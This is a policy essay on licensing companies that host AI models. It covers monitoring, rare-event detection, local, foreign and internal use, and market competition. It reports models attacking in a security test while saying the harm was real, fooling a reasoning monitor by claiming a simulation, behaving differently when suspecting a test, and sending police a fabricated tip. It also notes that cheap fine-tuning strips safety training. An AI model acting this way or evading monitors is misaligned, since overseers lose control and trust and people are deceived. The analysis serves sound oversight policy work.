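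After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said it would cause real harm. That result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

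This makes a questionnaire a poor way for an operator to test a model's safety. A model could give excellent answers to a thousand questions about what it should do and still behave badly halfway through a long task.

Anthropic's replays seem to contradict AISI's. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. In AISI's experiment, new information made no difference. This may be because AISI added facts to a summary, while Anthropic changed the model's own reasoning, and because AISI made its edits when the model was about to act. Anthropic's replays from the middle of the attack or near its end fit this explanation. The model stopped by itself in only 2% of them, and in 5% when the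 record made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum", but only as a hypothesis.

If that is right, an operator that warns the model early may prevent an attack, but once the attack has started, something outside the model has to stop it.

### What a licence would have changed

Filters might have been enough to detect the behaviour. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public model, Fable 5, would have flagged it immediately. The filters were off because AISI was an approved tester. A licence could require operators to keep filters on by default, but any sensible licence would have allowed this exception, since a tester cannot measure what a model can do if a filter keeps blocking it.

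The licence would therefore have needed conditions on the exemption. It could have required Anthropic to confirm that the tester was watching the agents in real time, had limited their internet access, and had checked that the task could be completed by permitted means. AISI has since adopted similar measures. The licence could also have let Anthropic run its filter without blocking anything and send the alerts to AISI. The test would have gone ahead unchanged, and someone might have noticed the problem on 25 July.

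Sandboxing conditions would have helped less. They cover tools that run on the operator's servers, and these ran on AISI's.

Detection also depends on which monitor is used. In its September assessment, Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught three of the earlier incidents. Its filters against hacking would have blocked all three, and a system that screens risky actions in its coding product would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's persuasive written claim that its surroundings were simulated. Visible reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, is becoming a less reliable signal in general. The authority should therefore test whether C's monitors still work when they see only the model's actions.

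### An illustration with rare events

AISI's incident happened under unusual conditions, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Serious misaligned behaviour may be extremely rare in ordinary use. The illustrative figures below assume one event in every 10 million requests.

If a model shows misaligned behaviour in one of every 10 million responses, a developer that runs 10,000 tests before release has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. The developer would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance. An operator that answers a billion requests a day would encounter it, on average, 100 times daily.

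Suppose the operator has a respectable monitor, one that catches 90% of instances of misaligned behaviour and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests.

| | Requests | Events | Events flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 10 |
| Small host, one day | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 100 |
| 100 small hosts, one day | 10 million | 1 | 0.9 | 10,000 |
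| Large operator, one day | 1 billion | 100 | 90 | 1 million |

The large operator gets 90 true flags among about a million false ones, so one flag in 11,000 is real. If a person needs two minutes to check each flag, the operator would need over 4,000 reviewers. A second, slower monitor could check the flags before people do. If it also caught 90% of the real events and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would leave 81 real events among roughly 1,000 false alarms, which five people could read in a day.

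Using two monitors works only if they make different mistakes. If both read the model's reasoning and the reasoning is persuasive, the second may repeat the first one's error. To avoid this, one monitor could read the reasoning while the other looks only at actions.

Anthropic has done a search on this scale. After it found the fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. This first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, comprising seven runs, and nothing else as serious. That is one relevant run for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. This ratio doesn't measure how often models misbehave, because the first stage looked for internet access and the transcripts came from tests and training. But the search shows that a large company can examine this much material and may find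 very little. A narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 and came to light only in August.

C, a small host with 100,000 requests a day, has a different problem, because it would encounter only one event every 100 days on average. One employee could review its 100 daily false alarms in a little over three hours, which is manageable, but would read about 10,000 of them for every real event and might well stop taking them seriously. If C replaced its model every two months, it would have a 55% chance of encountering no events with a given model.

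Pooling reports would help small hosts. A hundred hosts of C's size, all serving the same weights, would together see an event about once a day. The proportion of false alarms would be no lower, but the authority could see when several hosts had reported the same strange behaviour. It could also narrow down the cause. If hosts with different serving stacks report the same behaviour, the fault is probably in the weights. If only C reports it, C should check its own software first.

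Assuming a constant rate is unrealistic. In AISI's set-up Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of runs, so ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem. A test of the right situation can therefore find in an afternoon what an operator might take months to notice, but the tester has to know which situation to test. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution, and its pre-release audits gave no sign of misbehaviour this severe. Testing is better than monitoring for dangers that someone has thought of, but monitoring is better for the rest.

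### Separate calls

The illustration treats each request as independent, but an agent's work may take thousands of requests. Anthropic's four incidents came from runs of about 10 to 34 hours. Any single step, such as opening an account or uploading a file, could be harmless. C would have to link the steps, which is easy if they come from one session and harder if the pharmacy's software sends each request separately. Ansari notes that hostile users can also spread requests over many accounts. A misaligned agent that opened its own accounts could spread its requests in the same way without planning to.

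Operators may miss misaligned behaviour even when they have complete logs. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model found the form during a test involving randomly chosen websites. An operator would have seen a model filling in a web form, which agents do all the time. To recognise the lie, the operator would have had to ask how a language model could have witnessed anything.

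Anthropic had trained the model, was serving it and was running the test, so no company was better placed to notice. The police still criticised it for taking two months to report the tip. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, adds that Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed. US officials then told AI companies to notify affected parties and to fix security incidents involving their models. An operator licence could make these permanent duties. The police department's experience also suggests giving outsiders an easy way to report, because the person who receives a strange message may recognise it as false long before the operator does.

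### Motive, and models that suspect a test

An operator also has reasons not to look for misaligned behaviour. If it finds any, it may have to report it, restrict the model and lose customers to a competitor that has not looked. A promise of leniency for honest reports helps only after the operator has found something.

The authority could test C's monitors by sending them 100 recorded examples of misaligned behaviour, mixed with ordinary traffic, and counting how many they flag. If they flagged 90, the authority could estimate that the true detection rate is between roughly 84% and 96%. It couldn't calculate this rate from real events, because nobody knows how many of those the monitors miss. The authority should use examples that differ from those C used to build its monitors, and would have to replace the examples regularly.

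Recorded examples can test the monitor, but testing the model is harder because recent models often recognise a test and may behave better during one. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, it examined the model's internal workings to see whether the model's suspicion that it was being tested had affected a real choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the suspicion had affected a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not say how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

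AISI had the same difficulty. Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often wrote that someone might be testing its alignment. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much. They think bad results still mean something, because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use. A model that misbehaves whenever it suspects a simulation could therefore misbehave with a customer.

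Operators have an advantage that no test laboratory can fully match, because their customers' requests are real. If a model is less careful at work than in tests, the difference is most likely to show in C's logs. C could compare the model's conduct in ordinary sessions with its conduct in sessions where it mentions being tested. This would take little work, but it would miss a model whose written reasoning showed no signs that it suspected a test.

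### Noticing and repairing

After OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery, it first changed the system prompt and then restored the previous version of the model. An operator could have taken both steps without knowing how the model was trained. These steps removed the harm from the service but did not fix the updated weights. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI had to change how it trained and tested its models, which was a developer's job.

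C can do the same with an open-weight model. It could also try to fine-tune the fault away, but that would make it a developer of new weights and might hide the behaviour without removing the cause. Even with its own training data, Anthropic could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, though it found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it. C doesn't have the data to do this, and usually doesn't have the money either.

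| Where the fault lies | Can C notice it? | What can C do? | Who can repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sometimes; more easily if hosts pool reports | Restrict the model, go back to an earlier one or withdraw it | The developer |
| Serving stack | Usually, by comparing the service with a reference copy | Correct its own settings or software | C |
| Agents, tools and users together | Only in traffic that crosses its servers | Slow down or cut off the agents | Usually the deployer |

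An operator licence can therefore address faults in the serving stack almost completely. It can only partly address faults in the weights, because C can contain them but needs the developer to repair them. If the developer of an open-weight model is gone, containment may be all anyone can do, and C is then the right company to license because there is no better candidate.

The licence is weakest for faults that arise when agents, tools and users interact. C may notice that an agent is behaving oddly, but the pharmacy knows what the agent was supposed to do, which other agents it works with and who may approve its actions. The authority would need to hear from deployers too, at least those that give agents control over money, medicines or important computer systems.

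## Models run outside the licence: local, foreign and internal use

The pharmacy's agents send their requests through a company that would need a licence. But other people could use a powerful model without a licensed operator by running downloaded weights at home, buying access from a host abroad, or working for a developer that keeps its newest model inside the company. Each of these gaps needs a different remedy, and internal use is probably the most serious gap for misaligned behaviour.

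### How far home computers trail

Lee, Li and Widder (2026) point out in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* that most people reach language models through a company's servers. How much use outside those servers matters depends on how capable a model someone can run on their own.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best had been 6 to 12 months earlier. The card's memory limits the size of the model. If each parameter (a single number in the model's weights) is compressed to four bits, Nvidia's RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters and still process about 8,000 tokens at a time. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens before it answers, and by the same arithmetic the extra memory needed would lower the limit to about 25 billion parameters.

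The largest open-weight models are far too big for such a card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). With the same compression, its weights alone would fill nearly 50 of these cards.

Epoch's estimate is over a year old, but newer evidence suggests a similar gap. In August 2026 the newsletter The Innermost Loop (2026) reported that a 17-gigabyte model from Alibaba, small enough to run on a gaming card, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro on one index. In April, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. If both are right, a home computer in August 2026 could do roughly what the best models did a year before, though the two comparisons used different tests. Local models can keep improving without better hardware. *Two Years of Local AI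 on a Laptop* (2026) found that the score of the best model a top-end laptop could run rose from 10 to 47 on the same index between May 2024 and May 2026, while the laptop's memory stayed the same.

Open-weight models that need a server are closer to the frontier. In early 2026 they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. On 3 December Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag is longer in hacking, where the best open-weight model matches closed ones from six or seven months earlier, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two,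 but adds that private tests may exaggerate it, because testers often use outside hosts that sometimes serve the models badly.

Scores may also overstate how capable small models are. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes using one in a small software business. The graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but the model still needed supervision. It got stuck in loops and made things up, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card.

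These lags give an authority some warning. Suppose an official test shows in January that a closed model can break into hospital networks. Downloadable weights with the same ability might appear between May and August, and a version for home computers around the following January. Hospitals could use those months to repair their systems.

### Which harms need a data centre

A home computer generates text slowly, but many harmful uses require little text. The computer in the earlier illustration produced 4.3 million tokens a day, enough for about 14,000 scam emails of 300 tokens each. It could write instructions for making a poison in a few minutes.

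The model's own safeguards would not be much of an obstacle. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, undid a model's safety training. This worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service as well as on an open-weight model. OpenAI can refuse a customer's training examples, but nobody can block the examples someone uses to fine-tune a model on a home computer.

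Other harms do need scale. Someone who wanted hundreds of agents to attack different companies at once would need servers like the ones C rents. At the earlier illustrative rate of one misaligned response in 10 million, a person who sends a local model 200 requests a day would see one every 137 years on average. A million such people would together see 20 a day, but nobody would have the logs needed to connect the cases.

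The gap left by local use is therefore widest for deliberate misuse by a patient person with a model of last year's ability. An operator licence can do little about this. Criminal law still applies, and Howard's advice to protect the targets works best here, because the lag gives them time to prepare.

### What local users depend on

Running a model at home takes more outside help than it seems. Lee and colleagues studied the 7,681 changes accepted by March 2026 into llama.cpp, a free program that underlies popular apps such as Ollama and LM Studio. Each new family of models needs new code before the program can run it, and the models' developers seldom write that code. The median developer contributed none of the changes for its own models, while llama.cpp's core team wrote about a third of them. The program has built-in tools for downloading and converting weights from Hugging Face, which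 hired the core team in February 2026.

Hugging Face could therefore warn users about a dangerous model, stop offering it, or make llama.cpp check a list before loading it. These steps would slow the spread of a new model, especially among people who want it to work with one click, but they would not stop a determined user. The llama.cpp licence lets anyone copy and alter the code, so another team could remove the check within hours, and the weights would circulate elsewhere.

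Lee and colleagues see this concentration as a problem and want policies that keep the tools independent of any one company. If those policies are adopted, regulators will lose some of this influence. In the meantime, a modest duty to pass on warnings seems reasonable.

### Hosts in other countries

A host abroad can answer the pharmacy's customers as easily as C can. The licence should therefore apply to anyone who serves covered models to customers in the country, wherever the servers are. China's filing rules already cover foreign companies in this way.

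The size of this gap depends on the country. Gomes reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%, and that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with graphics chips. Most large hosts' machines would be within an American authority's own territory. In a country with few chips, foreign hosts may serve nearly the whole market, and licensing would depend on whether they were willing to apply.

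If a foreign host refuses to comply, the authority could order it to block local customers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* claims that foreign companies always obey when the United States demands this. That is probably true of companies with American assets or partners to lose, but not of all companies, since offshore gambling sites have accepted American customers for decades. Customers can get around a block with a VPN, a service that disguises their location, though many will not bother. The payment limits discussed earlier would add some pressure.

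Mutual recognition is better for honest hosts. Two countries with similar conditions could accept each other's licences and share incident reports and suspension orders, so that a host would not need a separate licence in every market. But hosts might then apply in the most lenient country, so each country should keep the power to exclude a host based on the country's own evidence.

China's draft export controls show why a country should not rely on the exporting country's rules. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers. A Chinese company would thus need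 permission to install a restricted model in a Singapore data centre, but not to let Singaporeans use the same model online from servers in Shanghai.

By contrast, the American order of June 2026 treated access as an export. The Chinese distinction is a sensible way to keep technology at home, but it gives Chinese hosts a reason to keep their servers in China, where foreign inspectors cannot go. Because China's filing rules protect the public in mainland China, a host that sold only to foreigners would apparently need neither permit.

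### A developer's use of its own models

A developer can run its strongest model for months without serving anyone outside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this can be riskier than offering the model to the public. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other models. If something goes wrong, no customers or outside researchers are using the model who might notice.

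Kwon and Casper compared how three laws and one US Senate bill, S. 2938, deal with internal use.

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, except for systems built solely for scientific research | A general account of the company's safety process, and serious incidents. Detailed reports come only with market release |
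| California's SB 53 | Yes, but some duties depend on "extensive" use, which the law does not define | Quarterly risk summaries and incidents. The law protects some whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined word | Much the same, plus a register of large developers. No protection for whistleblowers |
| S. 2938 | Developers must hand over material on request, but the ban on unsafe deployment covers only outside release | Nothing, unless officials already know whom to ask |

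A model can also become more capable after it is assessed. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January, then spends February fine-tuning it on the company's code and giving it new tools. By March it may be much more capable, but the developer may have judged each change too small to report. Quarterly summaries would not solve this, because officials do not receive the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper's evidence is the text of the laws, which shows what companies could avoid but not whether they have done so.

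A drafter could try to close the gap by defining "operation" to include running a covered model for one's own staff. Most of the licence conditions would make as much sense when the users are employees, including logs, limits on agents' tools, incident reports and a tested off switch. A company that already serves a closed model would apply the same conditions to its internal service, and a developer that sells nothing would need a licence for the first time.

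Licensing internal use is difficult because developers cannot train a modern model without running it. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software scores the results. Developers also test unfinished versions constantly. If all of this counted as operation, nobody could train a model without a licence, and the operator licence would in effect be a developer licence. The same would happen if the authority had to approve each model before its first run.

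A narrower definition avoids most of this. Kwon and Casper suggest triggers based on function, such as whether the company relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. They also mention a threshold for total inference computing, which is easier to verify but a weaker measure of risk. The licence requirement could combine the two, applying once a model does regular work outside its own training and testing and exceeds a set number of tokens a day. If 2,000 engineers each used 5 million tokens a day through coding agents, the total would be 10 billion, ten times the lower threshold in the earlier illustration. The developer would need a licence to run those agents but could keep training models without one.

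A secret model cannot appear on a public list, so the list of covered models would need an extra rule. Developers would have to treat a new model as covered if their own tests showed it to be at least as capable as a listed one, and tell the authority in confidence. This would also give the authority more warning before similar weights reach the public.

The definition can close much of the gap without creating a full developer licence. Most of the new licence holders would be developers, but the conditions would cover how they run models rather than how they build them. However, a flaw from training could go unexamined until the model is in use.

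Enforcement would be difficult because a developer with its own chips has no compute provider whose records inspectors could compare with its reports. Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. They also suggest barring a company from releasing products until its internal use complies. An operator licence suits this approach well because the authority could suspend the company's public service, which most developers need for income.

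### Stolen weights

Kwon and Casper note that an unreleased model may be more valuable to thieves than any model on the market, while competition discourages security measures that slow the work. If a thief serves the stolen model to customers, the authority can treat the thief like any other unlicensed host. If the thief publishes the weights, the model becomes an open-weight model that nobody prepared for release. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep the weights secret.

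A licence can help only before a model's weights are stolen, by requiring every holder of a covered closed model to protect them. This duty applies to a developer that serves nobody only if the licence also covers internal use. When a developer lets several hosts run its closed model, the weights can be stolen from more places.

### Controls on releases and chips

For open weights, the obvious backstop is a separate duty on developers at release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish advanced weights only once there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Testers would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. In the United States, the duty would also face the free-speech objections described earlier.

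This is a developer licence for a single act, and it binds only developers within the licensing country's jurisdiction. An American rule would apply to Amazon's Ergo but not to the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is nearly three months closer to the frontier on Raschka's figures. Plan A, a proposed US–Chinese agreement that Astral Codex Ten defends, would address this by having both countries stop their large companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. That would be far more effective, but the public would lose far more. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

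Plan A would also require factories that make AI chips, companies that buy them and data centres that house them to register and accept inspections. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the rules for prescription drugs such as Xanax, and argues that it would barely affect ordinary people because an AI chip costs about $40,000 and no laptop contains one. The argument works for training but is weaker for inference, since a $2,500 card can run last year's models. A register of large chip holdings would help an authority find big unlicensed hosts and developers that don't offer their models to anyone, but it would not affect home use.

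*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger measure called offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. An authority could then stop an illegal host, even one abroad, by declining to renew the licence. But owners might tamper with the chips, and anyone who stole the authority's signing key might be able to unlock every chip. The system could also expose trade secrets or enable surveillance. It would take a long time to reach data centres, and chips already in use would not have it. Because the licence would control the chip rather than the model, the authority would need other technology to identify what the chip was running.

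A register of large holdings is practical enough to accompany an operator licence now. Offline licensing deserves research, but a statute should not depend on it.

### Does restriction push people elsewhere?

Gomes argues that restricting access can displace risk instead of reducing it. People who cannot get a capable model in a supervised setting may turn to forbidden tools, foreign hosts or smuggled chips, and officials then see less of what they do. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Gomes also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months.

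An employee who uses a forbidden public chatbot is usually still on the servers of an operator that a licence could cover, so the survey is weaker evidence of use outside the licence than it seems. The smuggling is more worrying. At $40,000 each, the network's chips would have numbered about 4,000. O'Gara and colleagues say that training a frontier model typically takes more than 100,000 chips, but 4,000 is plenty for serving one. On the figures in the earlier illustration, they could produce about 216 billion tokens a day.

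Neither example shows that restriction increases total harm. Some people who lose easy access will give up, and others will settle for a weaker model. Gomes also accepts that restriction keeps more activity visible if people have supervised alternatives, although those determined to evade it will still leave. An operator licence provides such an alternative, because customers can still use covered models through licensed hosts.

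Licensing could drive honest customers away from licensed hosts if identity checks took weeks or filters blocked ordinary work. A pharmacy, for example, might then buy a gaming graphics card and run a model itself, with no logs and nobody to report incidents. The licensing authority should ask departing customers why they left. It should also be careful about treating a fall in alarms at licensed hosts as good news, because the worst customers may have left first.

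The table lists the gaps in rough order of importance for misaligned behaviour. The second column is a judgement, because nobody has measured each gap's share.

| Gap | Share of concern | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Largest for misaligned behaviour, because the strongest models may run with the fewest limits. Small for misuse by the public | License regular internal work, protect whistleblowers and inspect in confidence | Expert inspectors, and a risk of drifting into permission to train |
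| Foreign hosts | Modest in the United States, large in countries with few chips | Mutual recognition, with blocking and payment limits for hosts that refuse | Slow negotiations and the loss of some lawful services |
| Large unlicensed hosts at home | Modest, but growing if smuggling or evasion spreads | A register of large chip holdings, and perhaps locked chips later | Paperwork for chip owners. Locks would add risks to privacy and security |
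| Local use | Large for misuse that needs few answers, small for rare faults | Tests before the release of weights, and protection of likely targets | Fewer or later open models, with little effect on foreign developers |
| Stolen weights | Probably rare, but severe | Security duties for every holder of covered closed weights | Slower work and expensive security |

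## Effects on concentration and competition

An operator licence would also affect competition among the companies that comply with it. The size of the effect depends partly on how concentrated their market already is, and good figures on that are scarce. Regulators have measured shares of cloud computing, and investors have estimated which developers' models businesses pay for, but neither set of figures shows whose servers run the models.

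### Who serves models now

The best official figures come from *Cloud services market investigation*, which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) completed in July 2025. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure each had up to about 40% of customers' spending in a £9 billion market, with Google third, according to Morningstar's *Amazon, Microsoft harming UK competition in cloud computing*. National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market* puts the two leaders' joint share at up to 70%. These shares are upper limits, so the individual figures need not add up to the joint one.

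The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it set binding rules for each company. In March 2026 the CMA decided not to do this for the time being, which Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls a surprise. The CMA instead accepted non-binding commitments from both companies, according to Tech Policy Press. These cover interoperability and the fees customers pay to move their data out.

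The EU has been tougher. Its Digital Markets Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. In a June press release, *Commission reaches preliminary position* (2026), the European Commission said that AWS and Azure should count as gatekeepers although neither meets the law's usual numerical thresholds. It cited high switching costs and signs that both companies keep much of the new demand for AI within their own ecosystems. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to confirm this in November, though the date could slip. The companies would then have six months to stop favouring their own products and to let customers move their data. AWS objects that the EU already regulates clouds through another law and that more rules could deter investment.

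All of this concerns cloud computing in general, including ordinary work such as storing a shop's accounts. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* reports that in 2025 the CMA thought AI still had a limited influence on competition between cloud providers but would matter more later.

The usual market share figures for AI models themselves come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) repeats its estimate that Anthropic receives 40% of what businesses spend on access to models through an API, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. These four shares give 1,600 + 729 + 441 + 64 = 2,834, which is above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines.

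But Menlo sorts the spending by developer. Meta publishes its weights, so much of the 8% attributed to it presumably went to hosts like C. If operators had to report how many tokens they serve, the licensing authority could publish the first reliable figures on which companies run which models.

### One company in four roles

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examined how the largest cloud providers and two leading AI developers depend on each other. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. In return, the providers received, to varying degrees, a share of revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The providers also gained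 access to confidential information about the developers' models, finances and customers. When it released the study, the FTC noted that all three providers develop their own models.

The staff worried that a cloud provider might limit computing power for developers other than its partner. Ramzanali and Rajan say the study includes an example of a provider giving a start-up lower priority for leading chips to serve a large partner. The study did not conclude that anyone broke the law, and its evidence from the companies ends in September 2024. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) describes the study's significance as uncertain under the present administration.

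Amazon is the clearest case of one company in several roles. It rents chips to Anthropic, serves Claude to its own cloud customers and trains competing models. It also owns a stake in Anthropic that it valued at $60.6 billion by February 2026, according to Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Amazon based that figure on internal valuation models rather than market prices.

Under an operator licence, Amazon would also have to judge whether Claude was safe enough to serve. It is hard to predict whether its interests would favour approval or refusal. When Amazon's researchers reported the flaw in Fable 5 that led to the June shutdown, they hurt a competitor's product, but also a company that Amazon partly owned and a service that Amazon sold. A developer in which Amazon had no stake would have more reason to worry that Amazon would judge its models unfairly.

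### Licences as protection for incumbents

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, overseeing more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he calls a licence first of all "an act of exclusion". In his experience, spectrum licences created quasi-monopolies, and the holders turned their economic power into political power. Broadcasters' licences originally carried expectations of fairness and diverse voices, but the industry gradually got these weakened or removed.

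The first half of this argument applies only partly to AI operators. The FCC has to limit the number of broadcasters because their signals interfere with each other, whereas an AI authority could license every host that qualified. Wheeler himself says that AI models are not scarce the way airwaves are. His political argument is harder to answer, because a few large operators could lobby for conditions that suit them, such as a costly certificate they already hold, and against those that don't.

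Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that licensing chatbots is unnecessary and harms competition. In Zhang's view, people can turn away from biased or wrong chatbots if chatbots have to compete with one another and with other sources of information. Zhang accepts that competition may not solve problems of privacy and copyright, and prefers transparency, tracing and audits to licences. The argument for relying on competition is reasonable for bad answers, because the person who gets one can compare it with another source. It is much weaker if a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, because the hospital cannot protect itself by choosing a different chatbot.

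### What a fixed cost does to a small host

Many licence conditions cost about the same however much a company sells, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A licensed company needs staff to protect the logs, investigate alarms, run shutdown drills and deal with inspectors, with enough people to cover holidays. If that took twenty specialists at $250,000 each, it would cost $5 million a year. These figures are illustrative, since no country has imposed these conditions.

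| Company | Annual revenue | Cost if all $5 million is fixed | Cost if $1 million is fixed and the rest is 1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small host | $20 million | 25% of revenue | 6% |
| C, at the size assumed for the comparison of laws | $80 million | 6.25% | 2.25% |
| Large cloud | $5 billion | 0.1% | about 1% |

A host that keeps 10% of its revenue as profit would need sales of $50 million to cover the fixed $5 million cost. The small host would have to raise its prices by a quarter, while the large cloud would barely have to raise its prices at all. The small host would also have to compete with hosts that avoid the cost by illegally operating without a license.

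A token threshold can also be much lower than it looks. Suppose hosts charge an average of $1 per million tokens. A company that serves 1 billion tokens a day would earn $365,000 a year. The illustrative host with 20 servers would earn about $3.2 million at full load, which is less than the cost of compliance. Even at 100 billion tokens a day, a company would earn $36.5 million and spend 14% of it on the licence. A threshold of 1 billion tokens a day may be sensible for registration, but the full conditions would put most hosts of that size out of business unless the authority made compliance much cheaper.

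### What happened under other rules

The best measurements come from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which is not a licensing law. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 leading websites around the time it took effect in May 2018. Websites use outside vendors for jobs such as placing advertisements and counting visitors. In the week after the law took effect, sites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, and companies belonging to Google and Facebook gained relative share. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, but it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

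The websites, not the vendors, made these choices. The same could happen to C even if it got a licence and could afford it. If the pharmacy fears blame for choosing a bad operator, it may choose Amazon because it expects nobody to criticise that choice. An authority could reduce this effect by stating that a deployer meets its duty to choose carefully by buying from any licensed operator.

New York's BitLicense is a closer legal precedent, but there is less evidence about its effects. Since 2015, companies have needed it to run most virtual-currency businesses that serve New Yorkers. Kraken and several other exchanges left the state instead of applying. By January 2017 the regulator had issued three BitLicenses, to Circle, Coinbase and a Ripple subsidiary, and had chartered two other firms as trust companies. Existing businesses that applied on time could keep operating while they waited,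 but newcomers could not start until they were approved. An AI law that gives existing operators time to apply would give them the same advantage unless it also required quick decisions on newcomers' applications.

In 2020 the New York regulator added a conditional licence, which let a new entrant start with the support of a company that already had approval. The first went to PayPal, which worked with Paxos. PayPal was new to the market but already had hundreds of millions of customers. None of this proves that licensing made New York's market more concentrated, because exchanges also failed or merged in places that didn't require a licence.

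The Chinese filings provide even less information about competition. The total of 988 suggests that filing is not limited to a few very large companies, but it does not show how many companies hold those filings or each service's share of traffic. Any new authority should publish applications, refusals, withdrawals and waiting times by company size from the first year, so that it can assess how its own licence affects competition.

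### Small developers and the hosts they need

Licensing operators could also help small companies. Under a developer licence, B would need permission for its fine-tuned medical model, and so would a university group or a five-person start-up. Under an operator licence, B could give its weights to C and sell through C's service, and neither B nor the pharmacy would need a licence. One licensed host could open the market to hundreds of small developers and deployers. This is the best competition argument for licensing operators instead of developers.

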